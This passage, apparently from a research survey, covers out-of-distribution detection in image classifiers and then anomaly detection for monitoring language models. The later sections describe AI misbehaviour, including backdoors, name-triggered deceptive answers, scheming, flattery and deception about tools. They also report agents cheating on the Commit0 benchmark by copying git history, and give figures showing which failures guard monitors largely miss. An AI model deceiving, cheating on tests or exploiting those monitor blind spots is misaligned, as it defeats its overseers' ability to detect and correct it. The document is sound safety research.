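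Earlier open-set benchmarks did not separate new classes from new appearance. In one of them, a network learns about airplanes, cars, ships and trucks and must then reject bees, porcupines and babies, so it is unclear whether it has recognised a new class or just a new background. Vaze and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which uses bird species, car models, aircraft types and a large set of ImageNet classes. Each bird picture has labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, which let the researchers sort the unknown species by how closely they resemble a known one.

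| Known classes | AUROC, easy unknowns | AUROC, hard unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| 50 types of aircraft | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.787 | 0.728 |

On ImageNet, the AUROC of the maximum logit fell by 5 to 6 percentage points when the unknown classes were hard rather than easy, but by about 0.6 points when the number of randomly chosen unknown classes rose from 1,000 to 10,000. By Scheirer and colleagues' formula, that increase raises openness from 18% to 59%, so openness as they define it evidently has little effect on difficulty.

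### New classes against new styles

The Semantic Shift Benchmark varies how similar the unknown classes are, but it does not set new classes directly against changes of appearance. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, did this for classifiers trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. They drew their novel images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, whose makers had gathered pictures in the same way. They then removed every class that might overlap with a known one. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream, and "viola" because few people can tell one from a violin in a photograph. They also excluded all organisms, since categories such as "herbivore" cut across the known animals. After 26 hours of manual checking, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained. (The exclusion of organisms makes the labels cleaner, but it also means that the dataset cannot test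 whether a detector notices a new animal.)

They tested nine scores on 13 networks. The next table gives the average AUROC for six of the scores. The familiar images are ordinary ImageNet photographs in the first two columns and sketches or artistic renditions of the known classes in the last two. A detector of new classes should accept these sketches and renditions.

| Score | Photographs against new classes from another source | Photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD | Renditions against ImageNet-OOD |
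|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.480 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 | 0.404 |
| ASH-B (reshapes activations) | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 | 0.462 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 | 0.359 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 | 0.378 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.369 |

ASH-B beats the softmax score by 5.5 points in the first column and does slightly worse than it in the second. None of the nine scores beat the softmax by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD. In the last two columns, the newer scores did worse than the softmax, and every figure is below 0.5, which means these detectors usually scored a sketch of a familiar object as more novel than a photograph of an unfamiliar one.

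ViM and two other recent scores detected renditions better than new-class images even when the two groups were similarly far from the training data. Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance from its closest ImageNet picture, using a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's confidence that it showed an ostrich stayed at 98%, but ViM went from ranking the image as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD to ranking it as more familiar than only 62%.

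The most surprising test used networks with random weights. These networks have not learned any classes, so detectors built on them should perform at chance. They did on ImageNet-OOD, but they consistently gave blurred images higher novelty scores than ordinary images, and noisy images lower scores. Some of the response to appearance must therefore come from the architecture and the novelty score rather than from training.

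The low scores on sketches are partly defensible, because classifiers often mislabel sketches and a warning about a mislabelled sketch is useful. When Yang and colleagues changed the target from new classes to anything the classifier gets wrong, the softmax score reached 0.768 in the sketch test and beat all the newer scores. This change also showed that the maximum logit had seemed slightly better than the softmax score on ImageNet-OOD because it gave more normal scores to familiar images that the classifier had mislabelled. The two scores ranked the new classes almost identically. Giving mislabelled familiar images more normal scores helps to find new classes, but makes the classifier's mistakes harder to detect.

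*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) draws the same distinction for text. It separates semantic features, which correlate strongly with the label, from background features, which do not depend on it. If a classifier has learned to recognise praise in film reviews, book reviews are a background shift, because words like "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise but the surrounding vocabulary is different. Because a dataset can differ in both ways, the paper sorts datasets by whichever shift is more prominent.

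This distinction changes how to interpret some results from Li and colleagues. They tested four scores based on the outputs of BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, with thresholds set to flag 5% of familiar sentence pairs. The scores missed 95–96% of pairs drawn from image captions, no better than guessing. But those pairs pose the same task with the same three labels, so this is mainly a background shift, and a detector of new classes should let them through. The scores also missed more than 80% of examples from a dataset that matches questions with answers, which is a more serious failure because the task itself has changed.

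### Two sources of error in the features

Li and colleagues also estimated how much a better score could help if the classifier stayed the same. They trained a linear classifier on labelled familiar and novel features as an "oracle" to estimate the best that any score could achieve. They did this for each pairing of four ImageNet networks with three novel datasets (ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist).

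Next they looked for the directions in feature space that were most useful for detection. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on the features of familiar and novel images together, and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This second oracle and the linear one both rely on novel images that a real detector wouldn't have.

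The two oracles divide the error of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance into parts. In an invented example, its AUROC is 0.70 and rises to 0.82 with the selected directions, while the linear oracle reaches 0.90. Of the total error of 0.30, 0.10 comes from indistinguishable features, because even the linear oracle can't separate those images. Another 0.12 comes from irrelevant features, because removing them eliminates that much error. The remaining 0.08 has other causes.

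In the real experiments, irrelevant features lowered AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, selecting the right directions closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the linear oracle. Their features already contained most of the information needed, but the distance gave too much weight to irrelevant ones.

Irrelevant directions can make novel images much harder to detect. If familiar features are Gaussian, their squared Mahalanobis distance over d directions has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). Suppose a novel image is displaced by 4 standard deviations along one direction and looks ordinary along the rest. The displacement adds 16 to its average squared distance regardless of d, while the standard deviation of that distance grows with d.

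| Directions used | Standard deviation of familiar scores | Added by the novelty | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 16 | 0.88 |
| 512 | 32 | 16 | 0.64 |
| 2,048 | 64 | 16 | 0.57 |

The same displacement is easy to see among 32 directions and almost invisible among 2,048, the number of features in a ResNet-50.

It is hard to know which directions to discard as irrelevant, because those that help with one novel dataset can hurt with another. Two methods, ViM and the relative Mahalanobis distance, are designed to discount unhelpful directions using only familiar data. On ImageNet-OOD with transformers, they performed negligibly better than the plain distance or did worse.

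Indistinguishable features are a more basic problem, because no choice of directions can fix them. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The network was 95% accurate on its own classes, but that task didn't require telling cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, although a person would easily recognize them as a new class.

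Scores based on logits have the same problem and another, because they measure uncertainty about which known class is correct. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so uncertainty about the correct class is reasonable. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the familiar set, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only around 0.6. Logit-based scores can also miss unfamiliar images. Networks trained on ImageNet made such confident predictions on pictures of striped textures that every logit-based score performed close to chance on them.

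Better estimates of uncertainty don't remove this confusion. Bayesian methods and ensembles are meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to settle on one model. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian final layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and out-of-distribution detection got worse as they added training data. More examples of known classes reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, but inputs from unknown classes remain just as likely.

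### Training on sample outliers

If a classifier has no reason to learn what distinguishes novel images, its developers can supply one. Outlier exposure adds sample outliers to the training set and trains the classifier to be unsure about them:

loss = average CE(prediction, label) on familiar images + α × average CE(prediction, uniform) on outliers

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the target. The target for an outlier is uniform, with equal probability for every class. With ten classes, a prediction of 10% for each gives a cross-entropy of 2.30, while 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others gives 4.15. The weight α sets how much the outliers matter.

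Li and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure and α at 0.5. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six test datasets. It did not help with handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from the natural photographs used as outliers. The classifier they trained with an extra "anything else" class had a similar limit, since it rejected only inputs that resembled its training examples of that class.

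The researchers tested both networks on familiar classes with a changed appearance, using pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes from two other collections and CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10%, and it also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to training the network to be uncertain over a large and varied set of inputs. That set may well cover a foggy picture of a cat, although nobody intended it to.

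This trade-off can still be worthwhile if a system hands every doubtful case to a person, but it is a bad one for a car that must recognise pedestrians in fog.

### Detecting new classes while appearance changes

Most of these experiments change either the class or the appearance. In practice, both can change at once, as when snow falls on familiar and unfamiliar vehicles. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 existing scores under such conditions by applying the same 15 corruptions, at their highest severity, to familiar and novel images. The table shows average AUROCs over five novel datasets, with ImageNet as the familiar data. The last row is the paper's own method, DART.

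| Score | Uses training-set statistics | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | No | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | Yes | 0.806 | 0.263 |
| Nearest neighbour | Yes | 0.759 | 0.378 |
| ViM | Yes | 0.876 | 0.303 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 0.910 | 0.507 |
| DART | No | 0.961 | 0.891 |

The relative Mahalanobis distance does better than any other existing score on clean images but falls to chance on corrupted ones. Three of the others fall far below chance, which means that corrupted pictures of familiar objects usually received higher novelty scores than corrupted pictures of unfamiliar ones. All four compare each image with a reference set of clean training images. Corruption moves every incoming image away from that set, so distance from it no longer indicates a new class. This reversal did not occur with CIFAR-100 as the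 familiar data, where the same four scores stayed between 0.59 and 0.66 on corrupted images.

Familiar and novel images remained separable, however. Lee and colleagues averaged the features of each group and drew a line between the two averages. Positions along this line separated the groups well under every kind of corruption, but the line moved as the corruption changed.

DART is designed to track the line between familiar and novel images without labels. It uses softmax scores to sort the first batch of incoming images into a familiar group and a novel group, then computes an average, or prototype, for each. It scores every later image by comparing its distances to the two prototypes, with a low score indicating novelty. For example, an image at a distance of 3 from the familiar prototype and 1 from the novel one scores 1 − 3/(3 + 1) = 0.25. DART then sorts the new batch by these scores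 and moves the prototypes towards the new group averages. It repeats this at several layers of the network, because blur does the most damage to the early layers and other corruptions do the most damage to the later ones.

DART works because the incoming images include unlabelled novel examples, which a detector with only training data never has. It therefore needs the novel images to be fairly alike. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five novel datasets in one stream, the AUROC fell to 0.681. In the main tests, half of each batch was novel, far more than most applications would see. DART can work when only 1% of images are novel, but it needs a good initial estimate of the prototypes. The two prototypes can also change places, and under some corruptions detection failed badly until the researchers added a check that swaps them back. Corrupted images from ImageNet-O, one of the five novel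 datasets, remained hard to detect, with an AUROC of 0.666.

A related problem is identifying what kind of change has occurred. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested this with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and five kinds of novelty: adversarial changes, mirror images, black patches, butterflies and handwritten digits. The Mahalanobis distance detected them with an average AUROC of 0.84, but a small network trained to identify the kind of novelty from that score was right only 50% of the time. Combining the scores of all the standard detectors raised the accuracy to 71%. The paper's own method, which compares images with a diffusion model's reconstructions at many noise levels, did about as well as the combined scores on CIFAR-10 and much better on ImageNet, where it was right 62% of the time against their 34%. Several scores together can therefore contain information about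 the type of change that a single score lacks, although the small network needed labelled examples of each type to learn from.

### What larger models and more data achieve

These failures may be largely limited to small networks with narrow training. A network that has learned to distinguish thousands of things has features for cats, dogs and much else, so it should miss far fewer new classes. Vaze and colleagues' correlation supports this view, and so do some of Li and colleagues' results. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, the softmax score missed 83% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-18, 77% with a ResNet-50 and 56% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large model trained on images from the internet. With the maximum logit instead of the softmax score, DINOv2 missed 45%.

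CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) averaged the predictions of an ordinary classifier (a ResNet-50), CLIP, and a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features. It compared this combination with the softmax score of the ResNet-50 alone.

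| Test with ImageNet as the familiar data | ResNet-50 alone | Combination with a large CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, similar new classes | 0.760 | 0.817 |
| AUROC, dissimilar new classes | 0.852 | 0.952 |
| AUROC, all new classes, with familiar images in altered styles added | 0.666 | 0.754 |
| Accuracy on known classes | 76.2% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy with the altered images added | 54.4% | 74.3% |

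Unlike outlier exposure, the combination improves both detection and accuracy, and it requires training only one full model. Better scoring methods also help. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list ImageNet leaderboard results in which CombOOD reaches 0.952 on similar new classes with a ResNet-50, and SCALE reaches 0.768 with the altered images added. Lee and colleagues also applied DART to CLIP, where it reached 0.963 on corrupted images, compared with 0.842 for the best existing CLIP detector. On this evidence, new classes can be detected under heavy surface shift, at least for natural images and for novelties that resemble one another.

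Larger models are still sensitive to appearance. Adding familiar images in altered styles lowers the average AUROC of the ResNet-50 by 14 points, from 0.806 to 0.666, and that of the larger combination by 13, from 0.885 to 0.754. When Li and colleagues compared twelve models of increasing size, the error from indistinguishable features shrank only slowly on ImageNet-OOD, and a large gap remained between the best real detector and the oracle.

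Some of the gains also come from earlier training on the "unknown" classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that detection on ImageNet-OOD generally improved with accuracy, but above about 75% accuracy, the training data mattered more. Models first trained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures came, did much better than others of about the same accuracy. Vaze and colleagues give the same warning about a vision transformer that did unusually well in their tests.

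Such experience helps when the classes that appear in deployment are new to the classifier's task but common in the world. It helps less in unusual domains. A medium-sized CLIP alone distinguished known textures from similar unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.618. Adding a ResNet-50 and a linear classifier, both trained on the known textures, raised the AUROC to 0.794. For a monitor that compares checkpoints, the equivalent would presumably be experience with many earlier training runs, which would help least with a kind of structure that none of those runs had produced.

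## Anomaly detectors applied to language models in use

Monitoring a finished language model shares features with both detecting unfamiliar images and monitoring training. The model stays fixed, as in the image experiments, but the aim is to find bad behavior by the model itself, which may occur on inputs that look ordinary.

### Unusual reasons for an output

In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and the owner wants to know whether the diamond will really be there. Normally the diamond appears on camera because light reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps it for a perfect fake between two video frames,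 the cameras show the same picture for a different reason.

More generally, let f(x) be a property of the model's output on an input x, such as how safe the diamond appears. On a trusted dataset, f varies around its average E[f], and an explanation attributes this variation to mechanisms inside the model. For a new input x*, the detector measures how much of f(x*) − E[f] the same mechanisms account for. It therefore looks for inputs that the model handles unusually, whether or not the inputs themselves are unusual.

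This is why proponents hope to avoid confusing a change in an input's surface features with a change in its meaning. A detector should not flag a picture of a cat in fog if the classifier recognises it in the same way as other cats. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, gives the example of a model that adds larger numbers than any it saw in training. The detector should not flag the model's answer if the model uses the algorithm it learned in training.

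Xu also discusses an AI that checks the date and behaves well only until day 50. If training covers only the first 40 days, the check always gives the same result, and any explanation of the good behaviour depends on that result. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation fails, so the detector can raise an alarm without predicting what the AI will do next. But the same rule would also flag a harmless change, such as the first time a model encounters the year 2024.

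Filan objects that it is unclear how broadly to define a mechanism. Under a narrow definition, learning a new board game involves new reasoning and would cause a false alarm. Under a definition broad enough to avoid this, the detector might also miss an AI that always waits for a chance to take over and finally gets one. As with the dog and cat breeds in Li and colleagues' example, the right level of detail depends on what the detector is for.

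ARC assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small fraction ε of the trusted cases, and suggests flagging a new output if some set of reasons explains at least 1 − ε of those cases but not the new output. Suppose that in 95% of trusted cases the diamond appears safe because nobody tried to steal it, in 4.9% because a guard stopped a thief, and in 0.1% for other reasons (these numbers are invented). If ε is 0.5%, the first two reasons explain enough cases, so the detector flags any output that depends on the others. It doesn't flag an output explained by the guard, because the remaining reasons explain only 95.1% of trusted cases.

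If the trusted data contain no attempted thefts, however, the detector may flag a guard's success as well as a hacked camera, because the two are equally unfamiliar. ARC acknowledges this problem and suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence succeeds, the diamond's presence explains both readings, whereas a thief has to fake each one. In 2022 this was only a sketch, and ARC had not yet adequately defined what counts as an explanation.

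Most experiments therefore use something easier to compute than explanations, usually a distance between activations. But activations also carry information about the wording of the input, so this substitute can bring back the confusion the proposal was meant to avoid.

### The "quirky" models

To test such detectors, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose answers depend on the name in the prompt. They finetuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 models. If the prompt names Alice, the model should answer correctly. If it names Bob, the model should follow a consistent but unreliable rule. For example, when asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, it should answer for Bob according to whether the city lies east of Greenwich, which gives the right answer for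 Tokyo but the wrong one for Chicago.

The detector's reference set contained only Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers only on easy problems. The researchers trained a small linear classifier, or probe, at every layer of the model to predict the answer from the activations. They combined the probes' outputs for each question into a vector, fitted a Gaussian to these vectors, and used the Mahalanobis distance as the anomaly score. They tested whether Bob's hard questions scored higher than Alice's.

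The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. Detection was nearly perfect on most datasets where the model had learned to give clearly different answers for Bob. It was weaker on state capitals, science questions and book authors, where the two characters' answers differed less.

A detector with these figures could still fail if its threshold were set on trusted data. For example, if Alice's easy questions score up to 20, her hard ones 30 to 40 and Bob's hard ones 45 to 60, the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 20, set on the easy questions, flags all the hard ones, including Alice's. Mallen and colleagues mention this difficulty and report only the AUROC.

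A more serious problem was that every trusted prompt contained the name Alice. EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiments, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising which name was in the prompt. In realistic cases, the trigger for the bad behaviour would probably be much less obvious.

### What changed when the names varied

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. Normal test prompts therefore contained unfamiliar names too, so an unfamiliar name was no longer a sign of anomalous behaviour.

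The extra names made detection worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition when the detector and base model (Mistral 7B) were the same. The Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B. The names may not explain the whole drop from 0.95, since the later study also used a different selection of models and datasets, and raw activations instead of probe outputs. But EleutherAI found that the original probe-based detector also did significantly worse once the names varied.

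Detection performance varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the mean AUROC of all the detectors tested and the AUROC of the best one for four of the ten datasets.

| Questions about | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
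| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic, but no detector was effective across all models and tasks. On three datasets, Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of names, so there was little to detect. On populations and sentiment, Llama had learned the difference, but detection was still poor. Choosing the best detector for each dataset also requires labelled anomalies, which a real monitor wouldn't have.

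Trying more detectors helped less than one might expect. Results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for a nearest-neighbour method and at 0.99 with those for a count of features never active on the trusted data. Johnston and colleagues conclude that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. Running several would add little protection, since they tend to fail on the same tasks.

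A second family of detectors, closer to Christiano's idea, estimates how much each part of the network affects the choice between "yes" and "no" and looks for unusual patterns of effects. Their results had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance, and they sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation-based detectors failed completely. But they were worse overall, and simply combining the two types did not improve detection.

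Detection was about as good on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.828 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral) as on those where they differ (0.790), so the detector wasn't just recognising wrong answers. This fits the aim of finding unusual reasons behind normal-looking outputs, but the result would be the same if the activations only encoded which kind of character the prompt named.

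Access to unlabelled test data helped, as it did for DART on corrupted images. A detector that also used the distribution of the test activations averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. However, the detector needs many examples of anomalous behaviour before it can find any, so it is unsuitable when the first occurrence could be disastrous.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) try to measure a model's reasons more directly. They estimate how far trusted examples can explain the model's output, and treat a failure to explain it as a sign of an anomaly. They tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has trained into a model. Across seven attacks on image models and four datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defences, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also beat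 the baselines on several backdoors in language models, including some in models altered to hide the backdoor from detectors that inspect activations. ARC had recommended backdoors as a clean test because they involve two distinct mechanisms, but a model's ordinary reasons for an answer may be harder to separate.

### Adding OOD detectors to a guard model

Developers often monitor a chatbot with a guard model, a classifier trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OOD detectors could catch failures that a guard model had not learned to recognise. Existing guard models were trained on so much safety data that failures new to them are hard to find, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of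 failure.

They combined the guard model with two detectors. One was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's own activations from those on safe training conversations. The other was perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, here one trained on the safe conversations. The combined score is

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

where λ is the largest weight that doesn't reduce the number of familiar unsafe conversations caught. This rule avoids tuning the monitor on the excluded failures. The threshold was set so that 1% of safe conversations resembling the training data would raise an alarm. The table shows recall, the share of unsafe conversations that each monitor caught, for monitors built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

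| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming in written reasoning | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Manipulating the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
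| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| **Average** | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The average includes the familiar kind of failure in the first row. Over the seven new kinds alone, recall rises from 31% to 39% with both detectors. Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks, scheming and flattery, and the detectors still miss almost all failures of the last three kinds.

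Feng and colleagues examined why. Perplexity is averaged over a whole conversation, so a lie of a few words hardly affects it. The Mahalanobis distance helped most where activations lay far from a line running from the safe to the unsafe training conversations, but many of the new failures lay close to that line. The researchers suggest that the guard model had discarded distinctions that its training didn't require, much as the classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks failed to separate dogs from cats.

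The result also depends on the false positive rate. At a rate of 0.5%, the guard model alone caught 33.7%, and its combinations with perplexity, Mahalanobis distance or both caught between 34.9% and 36.0%. At 2%, the guard model alone caught 44.1% and the combinations between 48.2% and 56.3%.

These false positive rates apply only to conversations like those in training. To test harmless novelty, the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. A monitor meant to detect danger was responding to a surface shift as if it were a semantic one, which is a familiar error. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set reduced the rate to 7.6% without lowering average recall, but someone must first notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless.

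Larger models mostly did better:

| Base model | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 36.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 40.4% | 40.8% |

The smallest Qwen monitor with both detectors slightly outperforms a guard model 20 times its size. The trend is less clear for Gemma, where the two detectors barely help the largest model. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained that model with unsuitable settings.

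More varied training data helped more than the OOD detectors did. The researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma guard model on six of the excluded failures and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each failure, and recall averaged about 52%. Recall on scheming rose to 82%, and recall on hidden tool use to 41%. Some of this gain came from similarities among the failures, especially the two that involve tools, so it overstates how well the guard model would handle a failure unlike any in its training data. On insecure code, which has little in common with the rest, recall was still only 2%.

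### Ranking behaviour for a human reviewer

All of these monitors flag cases automatically. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that lets a person decide what to flag. It analyses AI agents, which carry out long tasks through many separate actions, and shows a reviewer which actions are unusually common in one group of runs. The groups might be different models on the same test, or one model on different tasks.

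The tool uses a language model to summarise each action in general terms, such as "read lines from a source file". It converts the summaries to points on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions lie close together, and estimates how densely each group's actions cover every part of the map. For group g among K groups, the score at a point p is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_g′(p)

where f_g is the density of group g and the sum runs over the other groups. If one model has a density of 6 at some point and four others have densities of 0, 1, 1 and 2, the score is 6 − 1 = 5. The tool then orders the actions for review, favouring high scores but spreading its choices across the map so that the reviewer doesn't see the same behaviour repeatedly.

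The researchers used this method to find a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code that has been removed from a project. Some agents had looked up the project's history and copied the original code. After the test's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models also lost more than 12 points.

An automatic judge might well have missed this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another test, SWE-bench, it described looking up the history as "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they explained the trick.

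The measure of success is how many actions a reviewer must read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour. The table gives averages over ten runs on three tests, including ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass only by cheating.

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are confirmed misbehaviour | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Actions read, random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
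| Actions read, Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |

Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two tests, favouring actions that were common within the suspect group worked almost as well. The summaries helped most on SWE-bench, where the raw text of an action contains many names specific to one project. The summaries leave out those names. Like the corrections to the likelihood score, this is a deliberate choice about what to ignore, and it would hide any misbehaviour that depended on the names.

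Far more false alarms are acceptable for this goal than for automatic blocking. Of the first 20 actions Hodoscope selected, an average of 5.6 were confirmed misbehaviour on Commit0, 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench, so blocking all 20 would mostly interfere with legitimate work. A reviewer, however, needs only one real case to discover a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for, and each of the researchers' discoveries took less than ten minutes of reading.

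The number of actions a reviewer reads before the first discovery doesn't measure what the reviewer misses. Someone who reads 100 actions and finds nothing wrong can't tell whether the agents behaved well or the ranking put their misbehaviour further down. Zhong and colleagues note that the method is less useful when misbehaviour is equally common in every group, and that it can miss behaviour that occurs in only a few runs. The choice of groups therefore sets the alternative hypothesis, which is that misbehaviour is concentrated in one of them.

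Once a reviewer has found a problem, an automatic judge can search for more cases of it. The researchers added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to several judges' instructions. This raised the AUROC of a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, from 0.619 to 0.684, but lowered that of a much stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, from 0.967 to 0.926. They suggest that the examples may have led the stronger judge to focus on those tricks and reason less broadly.

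## What these failures predict for monitors that compare checkpoints

If monitoring training is similar enough to detecting unfamiliar images, the failures of image detectors should recur in training monitors. Each of the five predictions below starts from a measured or proved result about inputs. Applying these results to checkpoints is an inference that tests could refute.

### Prediction 1: the size of a change mostly reflects ordinary training

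Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow models assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to their own training images, because the likelihood depended mostly on smoothness and local pixel statistics. The distance between two checkpoints similarly combines important and unimportant changes into one number. That number probably reflects mostly whatever ordinary training changes most, so a small but dangerous change could look more normal than a large, harmless one.

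Suppose a monitor tracks a model's activations along three directions. Between consecutive checkpoints, the activations normally move at random along these directions, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. A dangerous new ability adds 0.5 to the movement along the third direction.

| Step | Movement along the three directions | Plain distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 12, 1, 0 | 12.0 | 1.6 |
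| Dangerous | 3, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.1 | 5.0 |

The harmless step is about four times as large as the dangerous one when measured by plain distance. The Mahalanobis distance reverses the order because it scales movements by their usual variation. If the movements follow independent normal distributions and the threshold flags 2% of ordinary steps, plain distance catches about 2% of dangerous steps, which is no better than guessing, while the Mahalanobis distance catches 98%.

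Research on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, suggests that most of the movement in real training is also along a few directions. SGD repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The loss curves steeply along a few "dominant" directions and very little along the rest, called the "bulk". *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gradient comes to lie almost entirely in the dominant directions as training proceeds. But *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?* found that the training loss stops falling when each update keeps only its dominant part.

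A loss with two parameters shows how this can happen:

L = ½(100a² + b²)

At a = 0.1 and b = 1 the gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length lies along a. A step of size 0.02 moves a from 0.1 to −0.1, the same height on the other side of the valley. It also moves b from 1 to 0.98, which accounts for all of the reduction in loss. Deng and colleagues prove that a noisy, high-dimensional version of this loss behaves similarly. If the curvatures differ enough, then at some step sizes dominant-only updates raise the loss and bulk-only updates lower it.

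*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several workers train copies of a model separately and average them at intervals. Training stalled or diverged when the averaged update kept only its dominant part, but keeping only the bulk part closely matched ordinary training and sometimes converged slightly faster.
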